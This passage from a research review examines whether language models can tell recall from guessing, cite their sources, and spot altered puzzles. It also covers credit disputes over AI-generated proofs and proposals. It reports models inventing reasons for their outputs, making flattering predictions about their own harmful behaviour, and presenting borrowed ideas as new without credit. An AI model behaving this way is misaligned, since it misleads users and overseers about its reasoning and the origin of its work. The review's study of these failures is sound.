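1. Accuracy: the report is correct.
2. Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes. If the model had guessed the answer instead of recalling it, the report would have been different.
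3. Internality: this dependence runs inside the model and not through its written output. A model that reads "probably" in its own answer and concludes that it was guessing fails this condition.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its state, such as "that was a guess", before or while reporting it.

A model that describes itself as a transformer because it was trained to meets the first condition but fails the second. The fourth condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

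A further test is whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning that it can report on itself better than an outsider with the same public information could. A model that reports recalling "Paris" doesn't show privileged access, because anyone who read the question would say the same. The experiment with two differently trained copies of a model would test for it, because the birthday questions give an outsider no clue about where the answers came from.

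A model can correctly report where its answer came from even without privileged access to how it produced the answer. But such a report is least useful when there are few public clues to the source, which is when people need it most.

### The prompt or the weights

The strongest evidence for grounding comes from experiments in which Afendulev and colleagues asked models whether an answer had come from a supplied document or from the model's own knowledge. According to the researchers, a model might produce its report by rereading the document when asked, by checking the answer against its own knowledge, or by using a trace left over from answering.

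The experiments rely on the model's *cache*. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers there, called keys and values, which later tokens can draw on through attention. Researchers can edit the cache after the model has answered and before they ask where the answer came from.

The researchers tested whether models reread the context when reporting where an answer came from. They gave each of four models, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and told it to follow relevant documents, so it answered "Tokyo". They then deleted the document from the cache, or replaced it with a sentence about Canada, and left the entries for the question and answer alone. None of the models' reports changed, although the models could quote the replacement sentence when asked, which showed that the edit had worked. When a model had answered "Paris" from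 its own knowledge, inserting a document that gave Paris as the capital never changed its report to "document".

The transplant experiment rules out the second explanation as a full account, because every report followed the copied question-and-answer entries. The words of the answer were the same before and after the copying, so checking them against stored knowledge would have given the same result both times. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. The trace was spread over both the question and the answer. Copying only the question's entries changed 30 to 100 per cent of the reports, depending on the model and the direction of the swap, and copying only the answer's entries changed 0 to 59 per cent.

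Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that affected the models' reports. In the two smaller models, they averaged the difference in the cache between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting three times this average reversed at least 98.9 per cent of reports about kinds of fact not used to calculate it. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent.

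The same edit also changed the answers when the researchers made it earlier, while the model was still answering. When the prompt included the Tokyo document and instructions to trust it, pushing towards memory switched 71 per cent of answers in one model and 51 per cent in the other. When the instructions said the opposite, pushing towards the document switched 85 and 73 per cent. The state behind the report therefore overlaps with the state that helps to select the source, though it may still reflect whether a supporting document was available.

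Runs counted only if they began with the expected answer and report. Between 92 and 100 per cent qualified, except in one condition in the smallest model, where about 82 per cent did. The reports were therefore usually right, though the task was easy, with one-sentence documents and a single wording of the question about sources.

All of this separates answers taken from the prompt from answers produced from the weights, but it does not separate recall from inference. A model that recalls Paris and a model that invents a birthday would both be correct to choose the label "knowledge", because it covers everything that comes out of the weights. Whether an answer was recalled or inferred is probably also harder for a model to report. An answer from a document has to be fetched from the document's own entries in the cache, but a stored fact and a plausible guess come from the same weights. They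 may also share much of the same computation, as in the small models that memorised false sums.

### Words the model wrote and words it was given

The words in a conversation also have a source, either the user or the model. Ranjan and colleagues adapted the human word-pair experiment to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In half the trials, the model received both words of a pair and copied the second. In the other half, it received one word and supplied a partner. In both cases, it then had to judge whether the second word was its own.

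When the question came in the same trial, the models recognised their own words every time, because the words were still in the recent text. They did much worse when they went through a whole block of pairs before any questions about source. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76 per cent of the supplied words but only 38 per cent of their own, and called the other 62 per cent or so supplied. Most of their apparent skill at recognising supplied words was therefore a preference for that answer, and their accuracy over both kinds was only 57 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The human error runs in the same direction. The models' confidence ratings didn't track whether they were right once the analysis allowed for the model and the condition.

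Lindsey found better-grounded judgements in a different test. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally answered that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the forced word. This time Claude tended to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it.

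Adding the pattern for some other word didn't have this effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced reply. Claude's judgement therefore depended on a state from before the reply, something like a record of what it had been about to say. This meets the grounding and internality conditions much as the cache transplants do. But the reason Claude gave was invented, so even when a yes-or-no judgement is grounded, the rest of the report may not be.

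These abilities are unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an artificially added concept only about a fifth of the time, even with the best settings. Lindsey calls failures of introspection the norm. The forced-word test also detects only a mismatch between a word and what the model was about to produce, and doesn't concern training. A fluent hallucination contains no such mismatch, because the false birthday is what the model was about to produce.

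### Words that won't come

Xia and colleagues looked for something like the tip-of-the-tongue state in models. They assembled 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families for the word that matched each definition. They counted a failure only if none of 21 attempts gave an acceptable word. The models failed on 15 to 29 per cent of the English definitions and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones, which were designed to be harder.

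The models could still pick most of these words out of four options. In English, words they recognised outnumbered words they didn't by about 11 to 1. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models had stored the words, because a model can match the options to the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted, the models chose the replacement in 28 to 41 per cent of cases.

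The main test therefore used no options. After a failure, the researchers gave the model the first letter of the word, or the first character in Chinese, and let it try another 20 times. They compared this with another 20 attempts without the hint. The hint raised the share of words recovered from 11.2 to 61.6 per cent in English and from 4.5 to 34.3 per cent in Chinese. A wrong first letter lowered the English figure to 4.8 per cent. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of unilateralism. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts after being told that the word began with "u".

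A first letter also narrows the search, so the model might find a word that fits the letter and the definition without having been close to it before. To test this, the researchers gave models the first letters of real words that were not the answer. On the same English items, models produced these words in 14 to 21 per cent of cases and the true targets in 53 to 73 per cent. Some of this difference arose because the targets fitted the definitions better. When the fit was equal, the target still led by about 29 points in English, though this rests on 44 items, and there was no lead in Chinese. It is reasonable to interpret the English results as retrieval of a stored word, but the question remains open.

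The effect also seems to be specific to words. The same hint recovered 2 per cent of the answers on 300 facts of other kinds. If a model fails to give a birthday, for example, supplying one digit is unlikely to help.

Xia and colleagues then asked whether the models could report whether they would recognise a word. A model could reply with a word, a label meaning that the word was on the tip of its tongue, or a label meaning that it didn't know. They measured the result with an *odds ratio*. If a model used the tip-of-the-tongue label for 80 of 100 recognised words and 50 of 100 unrecognised ones, the odds would be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, giving a ratio of 4. A ratio of 1 means the label doesn't indicate whether the model would recognise the word.

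The ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.75 to 1.50) when the question came straight after the failed attempt and 0.90 (interval 0.74 to 1.09) in a fresh conversation. How often a model used the label depended mostly on its family. In a wider set of 14 models, Mistral-7B used it 1,468 times and Gemma-3-27B 4 times on the same English items, although the number of recognised failures differed by no more than a factor of four.

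A weakness of the comparison is that the two groups differ only by degree, because some recognised words were lucky matches and the first-letter hint also helped recover some of the unrecognised ones. A model with only a faint sense of which words it could recover could score close to 1 here. Comparing the reports with which words were recovered using the hint would be a fairer test.

Signals computed from the models did better, though on the easier question of whether the model would name the word at all. The researchers tried four signals: the spread of the model's 20 answers, the probability it gave to its answer being correct, a probe on its hidden states, and the probability of the token "Yes" when they asked whether it would recognise the word. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, all above chance. When the model had to write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the number was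 no better than guessing. The model's probabilities therefore contained some information that its written rating did not. Similarly, the tiny model that always answered YES had output scores that ranked the arguments well.

Even the computed signals don't establish privileged access. The other five models' average failure rate on a word predicted a model's failure better than any probe did, so much of what the probes detect may be that some words are hard.

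### How much is stored about a topic

Models do better when the question is about how much they have learned. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people. Each person had one to eight short entries, each in a separate training document. They then asked a model to recall all of a person's entries in order, and counted the reply as correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and nothing else.

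Small models produced a random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models with enough training data usually stopped at the right number, and did as well on people with eight entries as on people with one. This ability appeared in all three model families, though at different sizes, and none of the models had more than about 3 billion weights. Merging each person's diary into one training document made the task easier, so part of the difficulty is gathering facts from several documents.

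The model could stop at the right point without knowing the number of entries in advance. The entries were numbered, so after the fifth it could try to continue with a sixth and stop if it recalled little. It would then be using information about what it had stored, which it might not be able to report. Stopping there still prevents one kind of hallucination, an invented extra item at the end of a list.

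Current frontier models can also say how familiar they are with a person. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Separately, they gave a model only the person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. For Claude Opus 5.5, this rating separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the account's posting activity over the past year. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 76 per cent of anonymous conference reviews by people it had rated 3, and none of those by people it had rated 0.

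The ratings reflect more than how active someone is. Among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17 to 56 per cent of those it had rated as familiar and at most 14 per cent of the others. But one model's ratings also predicted another model's success, as we would expect if the ratings mainly track how much someone has written in places where all the developers collect data. A model's ratings would demonstrate privileged access only if they predicted its own success better than they predicted other models' success, or better than other models' ratings did.

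Several differences could explain why the familiarity ratings were useful when the confidence ratings in Xia and colleagues were useless. The models are two years newer, and a name is a better cue than a definition. The test also included both famous people and people the model had never encountered, while Xia and colleagues chose words for their difficulty. Whatever the explanation, a familiarity rating is a verbal counterpart of the internal familiarity signal and has the same limits.

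### Could an outsider have given the same report?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested privileged access directly in *Strangers to Themselves*, but for a model's behaviour rather than the origin of its answers. They measured how 12 models and model settings behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different conditions. As a control, they asked each model the same question about "capable AI agents" in general. They also checked how well other models' predictions about themselves matched each model's behaviour. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

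| Source of the prediction | Given only a description | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test items improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without asking for any predictions, gave 0.53. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was peculiar to themselves. The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to make the predictions more flattering. For harmful behaviours, they were 15 percentage points lower than predictions for AI agents in general.

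This doesn't contradict the cache transplants or the forced-word test. When a model forecasts how often it will give in to pressure, it is predicting future behaviour, and it may have no internal state that holds the answer. In the other two experiments, the relevant state already existed because the model had just answered or was about to. Reports of whether an answer was recalled or guessed are more like those experiments, since the model has just produced the answer. But the control still applies to these reports, because a model could also get them right from general knowledge of AI models.

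Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

### Training a model to cite its training documents

A more direct remedy is to train the model to connect each fact with the document that stated it, so that it has a source to report. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each document an identifier and continued training an existing model, with 1.1 billion weights, on text that included the identifiers. They then taught it to answer questions and cite the identifier of a supporting document.

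The 100,000 documents contained facts about invented people, and each document's identifier combined the first three letters of the surnames of the people in it. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and cite "bro-goo-aus-joh". Training in citation covered only half the documents. The test used the other half, which the model had seen only in the first stage, so it had to apply citation as a general skill.

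Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document failed because the model learned to produce it only after the whole document, not after a single fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. When the model's answer was correct, its first citation was right 47.3 per cent of the time. But this added about 80 per cent more training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A variant that added less text put the identifier once at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, which made each answer longer. Shuffled copies of each document were also necessary. Repeating the facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations.

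Real documents proved harder in *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used document titles as identifiers and tested models on Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents. For scientific papers and fictional documents, a citation counted only if it named the one document behind the question. For Wikipedia and web pages, any document that supported the statement counted. The table gives the percentage of correct citations. All rows except the last are for a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

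| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons in citing only | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title after each passage | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples in the prompt | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

Repeating the identifier had worked on tidy invented biographies but was almost useless on scientific papers. Wikipedia articles are easier to cite because their titles usually name the subject, so a model can guess them. GPT-4.1 scored 93 per cent for accuracy on the questions about papers but got none of the citations right. However, it could write any title, while the smaller models could choose only titles that existed.

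*Active indexing* uses another language model to write practice material. Some of it consists of questions about the contents of a named document, and the rest combines facts from several documents and cites each one. This produced about 2.75 billion extra tokens from 390 million tokens of original text, roughly seven times as much. Larger models gained more from it, and in a separate test on the fictional documents the citations were still improving at 16 times the original amount. Repeating the documents with their titles raised the model's success at naming a document when given its full text from 27 to 75 per cent, but lowered its success at naming the source of its own answers from 8 to 6 per cent.

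The model does more than guess which titles sound right. Huang and colleagues sorted the fictional documents by how closely their titles matched the question and answer. Even where many other titles matched better, the model, trained only on the fictional documents, cited the right one about 40 per cent of the time.

These models have learned which document states a fact, which is different from reporting how they produced an answer. In one comparison, the actively indexed model named the right document 66 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it the correct answer, and 54 per cent of the time after answering for itself. It could therefore cite a source for an answer it had not produced, by recalling a separate stored fact, the title that goes with the content. Because the model can only name existing titles, it also attaches a real document to a made-up answer. Finding out whether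 the cited document contributed to the answer would still require retraining the model or estimating the document's influence.

A citation may be more useful to a reader than an account of the model's inner workings, because anyone with the document can check it. The reader still has to judge whether the document is accurate, because the best-indexed models correctly trace many of their answers to fictional texts whose statements are false.

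## Familiar problems that have changed, and old ideas presented as new

A model that doesn't keep track of where its answers come from can make two opposite mistakes. It can mistake a new problem for one it remembers and give the remembered answer, which no longer fits. It can also reproduce an idea from its training data and present it as new. Researchers test for the first mistake with altered puzzles. Evidence of the second comes from AI-written research proposals and from recent disputes over credit in mathematics.

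### A puzzle with one number changed

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial by changing as little of the text as possible. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

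The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder after division by 3, so the three remainders, which start as 1, 0 and 2, always stay different. If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and would have the same remainder.

The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a different yellow one, and after those 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer therefore changes to yes, and finding it doesn't require remainders.

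OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it relied on the remembered proof. It tracked a remainder, found that this no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the island could turn maroon. The failure of one argument against that outcome doesn't show that it is possible, and o1 gave no sequence of meetings that would produce it. Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzle or its solution in 38 of o1's 97 answers. In 22 of these, o1 gave nearly the original solution and got the altered puzzle wrong.

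All ten models in this test did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones. GPT-4o fell from 75 per cent on the hard versions to 20 per cent on the easy ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 63, and o3 from 88 to 74.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. They tested eleven models, and the best ones solved nearly all the originals. On the altered versions, the six closed models scored between 30 per cent (GPT-4o) and 60 per cent (o3), and the five smaller open models scored between 22 and 50 per cent.

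Not every wrong answer in such a test comes from memory. In one classic puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. But the new wording is odd, and one of the models wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as a person might well do.

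### Whether the models could solve the easier puzzle

A model might fail an altered puzzle because the puzzle is too hard for it, regardless of what it remembers. To test this, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of their altered puzzles new settings but kept the logic the same. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models in this test, and the average for all nine.

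| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Average of nine models | 68 | 52 | 62 |

Every model did better when the setting no longer resembled the famous puzzle. The models could therefore solve at least some of the problems they had failed, and the resemblance had hindered them. On average, the new setting reversed about two thirds of the drop in scores. Only o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as high as they had on the originals, but the original scores are a doubtful target because the models may have remembered many of those answers.

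A gain of five percentage points is only about three more puzzles solved, so the result for any single model is weak. The consistency across nine models is more convincing. Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the new versions, and people checked and sometimes edited them, so the rewriting may also have made some puzzles clearer.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

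Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. They were right 85 per cent of the time on the originals and 51 per cent on the altered versions. In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered versions, they had looked for a trick. By contrast, a hundred people scored 51 per cent on the originals and 81 per cent on the altered versions.

This comparison is less fair to the models than it looks, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, while many of the riddles were almost certainly in the models' training data. People who know the cowboy riddle by heart might also answer an altered version by saying that the horse is called Friday. A better comparison would give the altered versions to people who have just learned the originals.

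The researchers also measured how well each model remembered each riddle, by giving it the first 40 per cent of the text and asking for the rest verbatim. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is good evidence that memory of the original caused some of the errors on the altered version, because difficulty alone should have lowered both scores.

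Memorising the riddles did not make the error inevitable, however. Two models can memorise about the same amount and still differ greatly in whether they check that it applies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Claude's accuracy fell from 99 per cent on the originals to 30 per cent on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell only from 98 to 91 per cent. Claude looked for a trick in 78 per cent of the altered riddles, and Gemini did so in 3 per cent.

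### Newer models and more time to think

In the 2025 tests, newer models and those that reason at length before answering generally did better. On the altered puzzles from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in other ways, so extended reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

The 2026 riddle results don't follow this trend consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91 per cent, against 48 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4 scored 44 per cent, slightly below the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, and report that no model used an extended reasoning mode. The models therefore had little opportunity to detect the change, and might do much better with time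 to compare the question with the original riddle. These scores also don't carry over to models released since.

Instructions help a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told the five open models to read the problem twice, list what it states, avoid memorised solutions and check the result against the question. This raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is a sensible bet, because nearly every text that sounds like a riddle contains one. Someone who sends a slightly wrong version of a famous puzzle may also have meant the original. This is a reasonable defence of guessing, but a model that guesses should tell the user, as one did with the ants, so that the user can correct the assumption. If the model confidently answers 3/4 with no explanation, the user isn't told that it has answered a different question.

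A familiarity signal would help little with these errors, because an altered puzzle looks very familiar. It could even make them worse, just as a familiar name can suppress Claude's refusal to answer. The model would need to detect a mismatch between the puzzle it remembers and the one in the prompt. The three puzzle studies examined only the models' outputs, so the models could have a mismatch signal and not use it.

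### Remembering an idea without its source

People sometimes recall an idea and mistake it for a new one of their own. Psychologists call this *cryptomnesia*. In 1976, for example, a US court ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord".

In a typical experiment, people in a group take turns suggesting items, such as examples of a category. Later, each person tries to recall their own suggestions and then add new ones. Some people recall others' suggestions as their own, and some repeat an earlier suggestion as if it were new. Both are failures of source monitoring, in which a person remembers an idea but forgets where it came from.

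A language model can produce the same result for a different reason. The person usually had information about the source at some point, whereas ordinary training never requires a model to store it. Asking for a "novel" proposal also makes the model likely to call its answer novel, whatever the answer contains. The comparison with cryptomnesia is therefore about the model's behavior and doesn't require the model to feel that the idea is its own.

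### Research proposals with existing methods

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with software from an earlier study. Other researchers had already published the other 14 to show what AI could do. Four of these were proposals from the same earlier study, and ten were papers from a system called The AI Scientist.

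The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that the document took a significant part of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors. Counting only the cases these authors confirmed, 14 per cent of the documents scored 5 and 10 per cent scored 4, a total of 24 per cent. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors raises the total to 36 per cent. None of the documents credited the papers they resembled.

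One of the published examples proposed estimating a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A previous paper had called the same structure a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The rest of the method also matched that paper's step by step, and the paper's authors agreed that the proposal had copied their work. In the earlier study, expert reviewers had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones, but they were judging quality and had no reason to search for a source.

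The 24 per cent may be too high, because Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, which could have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, researchers whose work was the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points, and the final figures include these corrections. A more serious problem is that the study had no human-written proposals for comparison. Researchers also reinvent and borrow methods without knowing it, so the study doesn't show that AI does this more often.

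The results also don't show where the ideas came from. The software that produced the new proposals first retrieved related papers and gave them to the model. Some ideas may therefore have come from the prompt, some from the model's weights, and some from the model working out a method that others had already found. Separating these sources would require a record of the prompt and the retraining and influence methods that trace an output to its training data.

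### What the model produced and what its makers announced

People arguing about novelty in AI mathematics often conflate the content of a proof, the credit given in the paper and the claims made in the publicity.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The model's literature search was useful, but the executive had described it wrongly, and he deleted the post. AI systems have since solved open Erdős problems themselves, including one from 1946.

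In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its model Astra. The press release said that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI has since corrected the press release.

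One of these results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in a space with a thousand or more dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but presents it as new. Miller told Howlett that the pattern looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

The other result answered a long-standing question about groups, which are sets whose elements combine by certain rules. It showed that at least one group can't be faithfully approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. The key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit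 the paper's ideas, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

Both results were new, although important parts of their proofs were not. Much human mathematics also combines published ideas in new ways, and mathematicians accept this if the paper cites them. The complaint about the result on balls concerns the credit given in the proof itself, while the complaint about the result on groups is, by Fournier-Facio's account, mostly about the press release.

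### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most serious dispute concerns private work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast, is a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

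Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released proofs of closely related results. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It says it learned only later whose work the rumours were about.

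Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the pair's Codex sessions and whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. The drafts could have reached the model through its prompt in the first case, or through its weights in the second. Buckmaster writes that OpenAI said the model didn't look up user data, and that the company didn't answer the question about training. In the statement, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he adds "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

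In its announcement, OpenAI denied that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, OpenAI told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

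That period includes the pair's breakthrough, which *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates to 15 August. But they had worked on the problem for almost a year, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout. The two-month statement doesn't cover the earlier sessions, so the more cautious statement from the day before still applies to those.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear to be different. If so, that is some evidence against direct copying. Even a close resemblance would not have proved copying, because both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two Spanish mathematicians had shown how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but only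 with an external force not smooth enough for the prize problem. Both AI-assisted efforts seem to have overcome that obstacle.

If any of the earlier sessions entered the training data, they might have made the model slightly better at mathematics in general, or taught it an idea that the proof needed. The definitive test would be to retrain the model without them, but only OpenAI could do that, and it would be extremely expensive. As a cheaper first step, OpenAI could let an independent party search its training data for the pair's drafts.

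The proof is correct whatever the answer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone but raises questions about authorship and credit. It notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the work together.

### How to check that something is new

"This is new" is a factual claim that no earlier work contains the result, the argument or whatever else is being called new. A model can make this claim falsely, just as it can invent a birthday. A correct proof doesn't make the claim true, since a proof checker such as Lean would also accept a valid proof copied from a 2016 paper.

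Even a perfect internal signal of where an idea came from would not show whether the idea was new. Suppose a model works out a theorem that someone has already published in a journal missing from its training data. The model could truthfully report that it had not recalled the theorem, but the theorem would still not be new. The signal would show what the model had drawn on, which matters for credit, but novelty depends on what other people have already done.

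A literature search can check that claim directly, because it can find an earlier version of the idea whether the model recalled it or reinvented it. The search can therefore partly replace a signal that the model lacks. Gupta and Pruthi's tests give some idea of how well this works. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 published papers as new proposals, then asked two models to detect the copying under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of copied ideas that the models detected.

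| Information available | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own memory | 1.3 | 32.7 |
| A search of the academic literature | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| The source paper itself | 88.8 | 89.0 |

The models could usually recognise a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Search helped both models considerably. GPT-4o may have scored higher from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so these figures don't show how often the models would mistake an original idea for a copy.

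A search that finds nothing is therefore only partial evidence that an idea is new. If 25 of 100 ideas are copies, and a search catches 60 per cent of copies with no false alarms, it will flag 15 ideas and pass 85, of which 10, or about 12 per cent, are copies. Real searches can do worse. The software that produced the AI-written proposals included a search for similar papers, but this removed only about 1 per cent of them, and the proposals that most closely matched earlier work had passed it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave it.

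Search works best when an idea is public and keeps its usual name. A change of vocabulary can hide a match, as with the "resonance graph", and no literature search would have found Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished drafts. A model that has searched can still list the databases and terms it used and the closest earlier work it found. An expert can then repeat the search, try other terms and judge whether the result differs enough from earlier work to be called new.

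## How many false statements follow when facts and guesses cannot be told apart

A base model answering without search has only its weights to draw on. If someone asks it for a birthday that its training text never mentioned, nothing in the weights favours the right date over the other 364. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often such a model must say something false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Anyone with the training text could estimate the resulting minimum error rate by counting facts.

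### Facts that follow no rule

The argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a *systematic* fact. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair.

In the mathematical version, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of options, independently of the other answers. A birthday has 365 options, so 364 are wrong. The training text consists of N examples, each a question followed by either the right answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid, so the text contains no errors. Users later ask each question as often as it comes up in the text.

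### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a small training text states Albert Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two town councillors once each. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of examples, N. Each statement of a birthday counts as an example, so the rate here is 2/10, or 0.2, even though the councillors are half the people.

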